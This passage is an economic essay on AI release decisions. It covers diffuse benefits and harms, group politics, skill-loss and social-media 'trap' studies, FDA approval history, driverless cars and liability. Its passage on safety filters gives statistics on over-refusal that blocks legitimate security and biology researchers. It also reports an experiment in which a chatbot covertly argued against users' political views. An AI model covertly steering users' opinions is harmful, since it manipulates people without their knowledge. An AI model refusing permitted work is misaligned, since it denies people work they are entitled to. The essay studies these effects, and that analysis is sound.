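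An appraisal that adds a bonus for unforeseen benefits must also allow for unforeseen harms. The NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast to tell whether the extra risks of open weights outweighed the extra benefits.

Being able to withdraw a release can raise its expected value. Suppose an unforeseen use is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of 20 per period, and leave the model's other effects aside. If the release is irrevocable, its expected value is zero. If the developer can see the result after one period and stop the use when it is harmful, the expected value is still zero for the first period but 0.5 × 20 = 10 for the second. Under these conditions, uncertainty about how people will use a model is a reason to release it.

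### Safeguards that block legitimate work

Developers can also restrict particular uses and leave the rest of a model available, as Anthropic does with the extra safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a similar policy for new technologies when a single tax is inadequate. A regulator would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and let the other sectors use it freely.

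Legitimate and malicious requests can look the same. The researcher who used Mythos Preview to find the flaw in HAWK was trying to break a digital signature method, as an attacker would, so a filter that blocks attackers may also block researchers.

Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones if most requests are legitimate. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1 million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95 percent of these and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. It will block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, about 21 for each malicious one. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1 percent, it would block 999 legitimate requests, about one for each malicious one.

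The 2 percent rate could still be acceptable. If each wrongly blocked request costs the user $5, the total cost is about $100,000, and the filter is worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents at least $105 of harm on average. If the blocked users are security engineers who each lose $500 worth of work, the harm prevented per malicious request would have to average about $10,500. Some engineers will lose less because they can rephrase the request or use another model, but some attackers will get around the filter in the same ways.

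These losses are less thinly spread than the $2 gains in the first example, because they fall on a fairly small group of biologists and security specialists, though many other people may benefit from their work. A developer can reduce these losses by giving vetted specialists access to a version with fewer restrictions. Small laboratories and independent researchers may find it harder to pass the vetting than large organizations do.

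Filters also limit what a developer can learn from a release. Solaiman and colleagues note that content filters can distort people's impression of how well a model performs. The developer can count the requests it refused, but it can't see what users would have done with the answers, so it gets little evidence of the benefits lost when a safeguard is too strict. To learn more, it could ask outside experts to judge a random sample of blocked requests. It could also choose by lottery which vetted applicants get the less restricted version first, then compare what they achieve with what the other applicants achieve.

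## Harms that are also spread thin

The harms of an AI release can also be small and spread across many people, rather than grave and limited to a few. A chatbot can leave each of its users slightly worse at math or shift their opinions a little. Reviewers who look for serious individual cases will miss these harms, just as they miss a $2 benefit.

### Four combinations

In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government policies by whether their benefits and costs fell on a small group or on nearly everyone. He wanted to predict who would fight over a policy, and he named each of the four combinations. The table applies these categories to AI.

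| | Harms fall on a few | Harms are spread thin |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits are spread thin** | *Entrepreneurial politics:* a chatbot saves millions of people a few minutes and helps a fraudster empty 20 bank accounts | *Majoritarian politics:* a homework helper saves students time and leaves them slightly worse at math |
| **Benefits go to a few** | *Interest-group politics:* an image generator saves a studio the fees it used to pay a handful of illustrators | *Client politics:* a marketing firm fills everyone's search results with cheap generated articles |

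Wilson expected policies in the top left cell to have trouble passing, because the few people they burden will resist while the many who benefit hardly notice. They tend to pass only when a skilled campaigner takes them up, as Ralph Nader did with car safety. People who claim that decisions about AI undercount diffuse benefits are placing AI releases in this cell too.

AI releases don't fit the top left cell very well. A carmaker knows that a safety rule will cost it money, but the 20 future victims of a fraud don't know who they are, so they can't campaign against the chatbot. A release also brings its developer a large, concentrated benefit, which puts it partly in the bottom row. A law that makes developers test their models fits the top left cell better, since it makes everyone slightly safer and a few companies pay for it.

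### Who organizes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to win such fights. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would win a group $100 million. If the group is five companies, each gains $20 million, so any one would pay for the whole campaign. If it is 100 million people, each gains $1, so none of them would pay for it, and each does best by leaving it to the others.

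AI developers are a small group with large stakes. According to Collis and Brynjolfsson's 2024 figures for the US, users together had almost 14 times as much at stake as the four main AI companies combined, but the average company had more than a million times as much at stake as the average user.

Companies' interest in selling their models weakens the case that diffuse benefits get overlooked. When a regulator proposes to delay a model, the users who would each lose 50 cents a week don't need to organize, because the company that wants to sell them the model will argue against the delay. It will argue less hard for benefits it can't charge for, such as research that others build on its work. People who suffer thinly spread harms usually have no company to argue for them.

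Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that organizations building AI systems don't bear the costs of diffuse harms to society, so they have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Kolt is mainly worried about rare, very large events, such as damage to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions, but the argument also applies to small everyday losses.

Developers don't receive most of the benefits either, so what matters is how the two shares compare. Suppose a release brings $200 million in benefits and $300 million in harms. A developer that keeps 7 percent of the benefits and pays for 1 percent of the harms gains $14 million and loses $3 million, so it releases a model that leaves society $100 million worse off. If it paid for 10 percent of the harms, it would hold the model back. But it would then also hold back a model with $200 million in benefits and only $150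 million in harms, which society would want. (Lawsuits can raise the developer's share, mostly for harms with an identifiable victim.)

### Products that people wish would go away

Estimates of benefits can also miss thinly spread harms. Surveys of what users would accept to give up a product rest on the assumptions that people know what it does for them and that their use of it doesn't hurt anyone else. Experiments on social media have cast doubt on both assumptions.

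Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61 percent who would accept less than $102 to do it. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarized. They reported being slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ).

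Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for up to 14 percent less money to give it up again. So they had apparently overvalued Facebook, but not by much. The experiment left out the 39 percent of people who valued it most, so we don't know whether they would have changed their minds too.

Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave while most of their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what would happen if everyone left together. They asked more than 1,000 US college students about four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid and whether their accounts stayed active. They considered leaving alone, leaving after the other participating students had been offered money to leave, and a shutdown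 covering every participating student at their university. These are the average answers of current users.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

A standard survey asks only the first question, and would conclude that TikTok is worth $55 to its average user. Bursztyn and colleagues show where the error comes from:

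Individual surplus = value of the product existing − value of being a non-user while others use it

Both values on the right are measured against a world without the product. Economists usually assume that the second is zero, since a product shouldn't affect people who don't use it. For TikTok, the first value is −$24 and the individual surplus is $55, so the second must be −$79. A student who stays off TikTok while everyone else uses it is therefore $79 worse off than if it didn't exist, and joining recovers $55 of that. The standard survey counts the $55 as a benefit but leaves out the $79 loss that made joining worthwhile.

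Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they repeated the experiment with navigation apps, students valued the apps' existence positively, so the method doesn't produce negative values for every product. The researchers' samples were self-selected, however. Only 57 percent of people who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

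The TikTok result also looks weaker when students answer a simpler question. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60 percent of TikTok users were willing to pay for a shutdown on their campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 percent. Nonusers favored a shutdown more than users did, and including them raises the average amount people would pay for one to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

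### Is there an AI trap?

The closest AI equivalent is an experiment in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). In it, 993 US parents of teenagers said how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent answered four times, imagining that 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average amount parents would pay was about $11, or more than 60 percent, higher at 80 percent than at 20 percent. At 80 percent, over a third of what parents would pay therefore depended on other teenagers using AI.

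The researchers also told about half of the parents about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later did nearly 20 percent worse on a math test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, but they would pay just as much for AI. They were more likely to support a ban, with 57 percent saying they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

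This looks like a trap, since many parents would buy something for their own child that they would rather no child had. But the evidence is weaker than for TikTok. The question about a ban involved no money, so we don't know how much parents would pay for one, and most parents who hadn't read the warning didn't want a ban. Follow-up experiments found no sign that parents took other families' use as proof of quality, which suggests they were paying to keep up. When the researchers asked parents who favored a ban why they let their own teenagers use AI, about 20 percent mentioned the risk of non-users falling behind.

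College students give more ordinary reasons. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite college, nearly a quarter of responses about why students adopted AI mentioned saving time, and about 12 percent described it as a tutor. Some students did say they felt they would be at a disadvantage without it.

AI is probably more like TikTok for some tasks and more like a map for others. Translating a menu with a chatbot makes nobody else worse off, but using one to write a better job application takes the job from another applicant, who then has a reason to use one too. Nobody has measured how much of AI's measured value comes from contests like this. If it were half, much of the $183 billion that surveys attribute to AI would come from people using it only to keep up with each other.

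Theorists have described other ways for AI users to harm one another. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models people choosing between a chatbot and an online forum that is more useful when more people take part. As users move to the chatbot, the forum gets worse for those who remain, and under some conditions everyone would be better off without the chatbot. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study what happens when AI-written text fills the training data for later models. Each user gains from AI today but slightly degrades future models. Baumann and Akçay also suggest that habits formed on trivial tasks can carry over to important ones, where the losses are larger.

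Both papers show that such losses are possible, but not how large they are. Baumann and Akçay conclude that collective welfare will certainly fall unless someone intervenes, but that conclusion depends on how strongly AI-written text affects later training. Models have kept improving quickly, so any such damage has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources.

### Losing skills

The math result that the parents read about came from an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems than students who never had one, but scored 17 percent lower than that group on the exam, after the researchers took the chatbot away. A second version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The loss therefore came from how the product worked,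 and a developer could prevent much of it without withholding the model.

Adults can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. If AI caused all of it, 6 in every 100 patients examined without AI would leave unaware of a growth that the doctor would once have found.

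In an experiment published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a coding task that required an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one, and they weren't significantly faster. The experiment was small and tested only one short task. How much the lower scores matter also depends on whether people will need the skill, since few of us regret forgetting long division once we have a calculator.

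### One percentage point

Persuasion is one of the few thin harms that researchers have measured directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and each person in the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

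Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's impressive results in persuasion studies haven't carried over to the real world. In one of those studies, which covered nearly 20,000 conversations, AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

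But small effects on many people can add up to a large one. If 50 million people who oppose a policy use a chatbot that quietly argues for it, a shift of 1 percentage point changes 500,000 minds, which could decide a close referendum. The experiment's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so in a divided population much of its influence would cancel out, but a company or government that wanted a particular result would push everyone the same way.

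An effect this small would also be hard to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 13,600 people in each to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations four times out of five, though adjusting for people's prior beliefs reduces that number. The absence of visible AI persuasion is therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against an effect of 1 point.

### The same complaint from environmentalists

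Long before anyone applied the argument to AI, critics of cost-benefit analysis complained that it undercounts the diffuse benefits of regulation. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued that the method is biased against protecting health and the environment. A factory's owner can say what a filter costs, but analysts have to invent a price for slightly cleaner air and a few prevented cancers, or leave them out. They also discount future effects, so at 5 percent a year, preventing a death in 40 years counts for about a seventh as much as preventing one today.

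Ackerman and Heinzerling, with Rachel Massey, looked back at three protective decisions that now seem clearly right, including the removal of lead from gasoline, and argued that cost-benefit analysis would have advised against all three at the time. Defenders of the method can reply that the EPA's own analysis in 1985 found that the benefits of cutting lead far exceeded the costs, and helped justify stricter limits. By then, researchers knew much more about what lead does to children, so the analysis could count this thinly spread harm.

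Cost-benefit analysis tends to miss effects that are small, widespread and hard to price. Environmentalists and people who want faster AI releases both point to this weakness, the former because it leaves out harms and the latter because it leaves out benefits. For a power plant, the missing effects are mostly harms from pollution, while for an AI model they can be benefits, harms or both.

### When the two undercounts cancel

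In this version of the earlier release, 100 million people still receive a $2 benefit each and 20 people still suffer $100 million in harm, but every user also suffers a thin harm. The table compares the true result with the results of two flawed reviews. The first leaves out every effect below $1,000 per person. The second counts the benefits to users in full but leaves out the thin harms.

| Thin harm per user | True net benefit | Ignoring all thin effects | Ignoring only thin harms |
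|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 million | −$100 million | $100 million |
| $1.50 | −$50 million | −$100 million | $100 million |
| $2.00 | −$100 million | −$100 million | $100 million |
| $3.00 | −$200 million | −$100 million | $100 million |

The two undercounts cancel exactly only when the missing benefits equal the missing harms, which in this example happens at $2 per user. A review can reach the right decision even if they don't cancel exactly. The first review always rejects the release, which is correct if the thin harms are above $1 per user, and the second always approves it, which is correct if they are below $1.

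Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble the first review, since they leave out users' everyday losses as well as their everyday gains. Surveys of what AI is worth to its users resemble the second. A user who knows that a chatbot is making them lazy can take that into account when naming a price, but the survey estimate still leaves out the harm to a classmate who now has to keep up. Adding these estimates to a Risk Report would therefore count the everyday gains without the harms to other people, and could lead Anthropic to release a model it would otherwise have correctly withheld.

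The balance also depends on who is deciding. If one company withholds a chatbot, most students will switch to another, so they avoid little of the harm and the pressure on other parents stays almost the same. A school or government that restricts every chatbot takes away much more of the benefit, but only it can free parents from that pressure.

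## Which mistakes can be traced to the decision

A company or regulator can make the mistake of releasing something harmful, or of withholding something that would have done more good than harm. Both mistakes are bad for the public, but usually only the first produces victims who can say what happened to them and who let it happen. The decision-maker therefore has an incentive to be too cautious, because it gets blamed for the first mistake and hears nothing about the second.

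Suppose that a disease kills 1,000 of the 10,000 people who have it, and that a new drug would save 200 of those 1,000. If the regulator withholds the drug, all 1,000 die, and no doctor can tell which 200 would have lived. If the regulator approves it and five patients die of liver failure, a rare side effect, a pathologist can identify all five. Only the families of those five would know whom to sue, even though withholding the drug would lead to 40 times as many deaths as the side effect.

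There are exceptions. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI models, describes a 1988 protest by more than 1,000 patients and activists outside the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People with AIDS knew that they were waiting for experimental treatments. Some harms are also hard to trace. If a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, the people it kills look like any other heart patients.

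### Three limits from the same evidence

Suppose that releasing a model brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. If p is the chance that it is harmful, a person who counts both in full should release it when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 100

This is true when p is below 10/110, or 9.1 percent.

An official might take the blame for all of the harm but bear only a tenth of a lost benefit. To that official, a safe release is worth 1 instead of 10, so the limit falls to 1/101, or about 1 percent. A company that keeps 3 percent of the benefit and pays for 1 percent of the harm stands to gain 0.3 or lose 1, so its limit is 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent.

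| Who decides | Share of benefit counted | Share of harm counted | Releases if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 100% | 100% | 9.1% |
| The official | 10% | 100% | 1.0% |
| The company | 3% | 1% | 23.1% |

At a 5 percent chance of harm, the release is worth 4.5 on average, but the official blocks it. At 15 percent, it loses 6.5 on average, but the company goes ahead. Neither has misread the evidence. A company that kept 3 percent of the benefit and paid for 3 percent of the harm would make the right choice, even though it ignored the other 97 percent of both.

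If the company needs the official's permission, the stricter limit applies, and the public gets only models with less than a 1 percent chance of harm. If the company can release a model without permission, its own limit of 23 percent applies. US law has no general requirement that AI models be approved before release, so the company's error currently matters more there.

The shares in the example are assumptions. The company's 3 percent is close to Nordhaus's estimate of the share of benefits that innovators keep, but nobody has measured how much of a lost benefit an official feels. The best evidence on whether regulators are too cautious comes from drug approval, which researchers have argued about for more than 50 years.

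### The drugs that never arrived

Until 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the US market because she thought its manufacturer hadn't tested it properly. But Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that the manufacturer had still given about 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, and that ten American babies were born with deformities as a result. Congress responded by requiring well-controlled studies showing that a drug worked and giving the FDA more control over testing.

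The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). If exaggerated advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned how well it worked. But demand for a typical new drug was about the same four years after its launch, so Peltzman concluded that the old system had wasted little money on useless drugs. The number of new drugs, however, dropped sharply after 1962. Peltzman estimated that the law benefited consumers by about $100 million a year. He put the annual costs at $300 million to $400 million from losing new drugs and information about them, plus $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

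Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings in 1973 to challenge this work. The FDA told the senators that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman had tried to allow for the earlier decline, and later replied that the agency's choice of "important" drugs was subjective. Nelson's more basic objection was that doctors often prescribe badly, so their demand for a drug is poor evidence of its value. If he was right, Peltzman's method can't distinguish useful drugs from well-advertised ones.

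Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name "just one significant drug entity" that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who wasn't a pharmacologist, declined. He pointed out that many of the losses were drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson said that in that case the study was useless. By that standard, nobody could show that a rule had prevented an invention.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, could name specific drugs because he had compared those available in Britain and the US between 1962 and 1971. He found that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects. His work influenced the FDA more than economic analysis did. One senior official there called Wardell's work "important" but found economic analysis of drugs "kind of ridiculous". The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one suspicious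 reviewer could block them. It began removing such bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell told Congress that it had improved markedly.

Peltzman and Wardell had both pointed to practolol, a British heart drug, as one of the missing drugs. It later turned out to cause serious eye damage in some patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The case shows why a list of products available elsewhere is weak evidence of what the public is missing, since releasing some of them may have been a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. It doesn't refute Wardell's comparison, which covered many drugs.

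### What regulators get blamed for

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings about drugs it had approved had been so frequent that it hadn't tried to count them. Seidman adds that it's easy to make any approval look unwise by describing the injuries and leaving out the benefits, which are rarely as colorful. A congressional staffer explained that holding a hearing without press coverage made no sense.

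Henry Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, describes the same incentive in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Approving a harmful product can end a regulator's career, but delaying a good one is "usually a nonevent". Miller thinks regulators therefore delay approvals whenever a new technology makes them uneasy.

Miller was reviewing *Reputation and Power* (2010), in which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the FDA's behavior to its need to be respected. The agency answers to several audiences, including Congress, the courts, patients, companies and the press, and their trust gives it power. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide did more than any other event to build that trust.

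But an agency that cares about its reputation isn't always too cautious. Carpenter's account includes a reputation for compassion, which the FDA put at risk when it kept AIDS patients waiting for drugs. An official's limit of 1 percent would rise if an audience the agency cared about started to notice delays. Congress made delays easier to notice in 1992 by giving the FDA deadlines.

### When reviews got faster

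Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay for extra reviewers, and the FDA aims to decide within six months on the most promising drugs and within a year (later ten months) on the rest. Reviews took an average of 31 months for drugs approved from 1990 through 1992, and less than 17 months for those approved from 1996 through 2001.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the loss was at most about 56,000 years. This upper limit assumes that the Act was to blame for every drug that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, and that those drugs helped nobody. By these estimates, the benefits were at least two and a half times as large as the losses. However, the paper calculated the benefits by converting economic gains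 from drug sales into years of life, not by counting people who survived, so its result, like Peltzman's, depends on doctors prescribing sensibly. The upper limit on harm also leaves out any side effects of drugs that stayed on the market.

*Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, from the US government health research agency AHRQ, summarizes Mary Olson's study of side effects from 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. The FDA had received reports of 17,797 deaths within two years of the drugs' approval, an average of about 57 per drug. Cutting the review by ten months was associated with 11 percent more reported deaths, or roughly six more per drug. Whether the faster review did more good than harm depends on whether ten extra months of access saved more than six lives per drug, which Olson's study wasn't designed to answer. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to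 Delay*, from critics of the agency, faults a newspaper investigation for counting the harm from bad approvals but not the benefits of earlier access.

Other researchers dispute whether faster reviews caused more harm. Grabowski (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no link between review time and serious side effects after adjusting for how novel a drug was and how long it had been on sale abroad before its US launch. The second adjustment is debatable because it may hide part of the effect of faster review. Faster review can bring a drug to the US sooner after its launch abroad, when there is less evidence from foreign patients.

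Deadlines can also create a rush. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA approvals bunched up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in corrected figures from Carpenter's earlier work, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later needed a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change the comparison substantially. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the 2012 data, accounted for other explanations, and found no statistically significant link between approval near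 a deadline and later safety problems.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm even if their findings are right. Judging by the available numbers, the deadlines probably did. This suggests that the old delays were harmful, but it doesn't show that the FDA had been asking for too much evidence, because the Act sped up reviews mainly by paying for more reviewers.

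### How much proof to ask for

To win approval, a drug usually has to pass a statistical test that a useless drug would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. Approving a useless drug is a Type I error and rejecting one that works is a Type II error. For a trial of a given size, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that the usual limits on these errors came from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product is much less serious than denying a dying patient a drug that works.

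To illustrate the choice, I assume 100 drugs, half of which work, and trials large enough to detect a working drug 80 percent of the time at the standard limit.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Working drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 35 | 15 | about 0.6 |
| 2.5% (standard) | 40 | 10 | about 1.3 |
| 27.8% | 49 | 1 | about 14 |

Raising the limit from the standard level to 27.8 percent leads to the approval of about nine more working drugs and 13 more useless ones, which may have side effects. That would be a terrible trade for headache pills, but possibly a good one for drugs that treat a disease that kills nearly everyone who gets it.

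In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimize the total harm from both errors, using data on the death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the standard one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the FDA was too lenient. The 2015 version of the study also gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

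These limits depend on how the researchers weighted each error, and a patient and a drug company's lawyer would weigh them differently. But the study is good evidence against using one limit for everything. The FDA has moved slightly away from a single limit. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses draft guidance that would let companies agree with the agency, in some cases, on trial designs that aren't tied to the usual error rate.

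### Should AI models need approval too?

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", as drugs are. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds with the history of beta blockers, a type of heart drug. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. It argues that nobody blames officials for such deaths, and that delaying a general-purpose model could be worse because it would slow medicine, cybersecurity and much of the economy at the same time.

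The essay also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. Most of those years are spent on research and trials, not on waiting for officials, so an AI regulator wouldn't necessarily be that slow. But even a review that met the FDA's ten-month target would use up most of a model's useful life.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, draws a different lesson from the FDA in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It takes no position on whether the US needs a new regulator, but it points out that drug companies have to prove that their products work, while AI developers rarely make claims specific enough to test. Policymakers have concentrated on risks, and the institute sees no clear evidence of specific benefits to weigh against them.

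If a safe release is worth only 2 instead of the 10 used earlier, someone who counts everything should set the limit at a 2 percent chance of harm, and the official who sets it at 1 percent is nearly right. People who say that regulators ignore the benefits of AI therefore have a strong reason to want better evidence of those benefits. The surveys of AI users have added some evidence since 2024, but hardly any of it is about a particular model.

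Whether developers should have to supply that proof depends partly on whether users can judge a product for themselves, a point on which Peltzman and Nelson disagreed. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet soon finds out whether it worked, but a patient can't easily tell whether a pill prevented a heart attack. The AI Now Institute is also concerned about people who never chose the product, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with AI. Proof of benefit seems more useful in cases like these than for everyday chatbot use. The institute also thinks FDA-style rules fit particular applications better than the general models they are built on.

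Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why general models are a poor fit for an approval system, which combines compulsory testing with a regulator's power to refuse approval. Such a system works for drugs because a molecule is a definite product, regulators can see who is testing it, and they know many of the likely dangers, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. With AI, it's harder to define the product and to list what could go wrong. A regulator whose tests are uninformative can't estimate the chance of harm well enough to apply any limit, whether 1 percent or 9.1 percent. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other AI rules could ease some of these problems.

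### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a form of AI for which both errors can be measured in deaths and injuries. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing the cars on the road when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In many of the scenarios, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades, mainly because cars allowed earlier would save some lives immediately and improve with experience.

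A calculation shows why a regulator might wait anyway. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Suppose driverless cars do a tenth of the driving and cause 10 percent fewer deaths per mile than people do. They would save 400 lives a year, but 3,600 people would still die in crashes involving driverless cars. Each of those deaths could lead to a news story or a lawsuit, while nobody could identify any of the 400 survivors.

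In practice, a single injury was enough to end one company's robotaxi business. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

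The reaction looks huge for one collision that a person had started, but Cruise made it worse. California officials said the company hadn't told them about the dragging at first, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. A regulator that relies on a company's own safety data has good reason to be harsh when the company hides some of it. For anyone deciding on AI releases, the case is also a warning about the 1 percent share of harm in the earlier example, because a company that pays for very little of the harm it spreads thinly over millions of people may still lose everything over one dramatic accident.

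Waymo, Google's sister company, kept operating, and by September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's published safety data, they had nine crashes involving serious injury or death for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Reporters can interview the people in those nine crashes, but the people who would have been in the other 91 don't know they avoided one.

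Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying crash data, so outsiders can check them. They are also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

If the 91 percent figure is right, Waymo's cars have met the strictest standard that Kalra and Groves considered, at least for serious crashes in the places where they operate. That weakens the case for keeping them out of similar cities. It is weaker evidence on whether it would have been right to allow much worse cars on the road in 2017, since a series of early deaths might have turned the public against all self-driving cars.

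### What courts can charge for

Liability law is meant to give companies a reason to avoid harming people. If a product injures someone who can show that the company is responsible, a court can make the company pay. But courts don't make strangers pay a company for benefits they got for free, and people who would have gained from an unreleased model generally can't sue for the loss. Lawsuits therefore raise the share of harm that a company pays for without raising its share of the benefits.

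Up to a point, this improves its decisions. The company in the earlier example keeps 3 percent of the benefit, so raising its share of the harm from 1 to 3 percent lowers its limit from 23 percent to the correct 9.1 percent. With a larger share of the harm, the company would be more cautious than the official. At 10 percent, its limit is 2.9 percent, and if it had to pay for all of the harm, it would release a model only if the chance of harm was below 0.3 percent.

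The company could recover some of the cost of full liability by raising its prices, since many customers would pay more than they do. But it can't charge people who benefit without being customers, and it can't easily charge users of a free product. Full liability is therefore most likely to block models that mainly benefit people who aren't customers, such as a model that helps researchers.

The lawsuits against OpenAI show which effects end up in court. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces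 more than a dozen private suits. It says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

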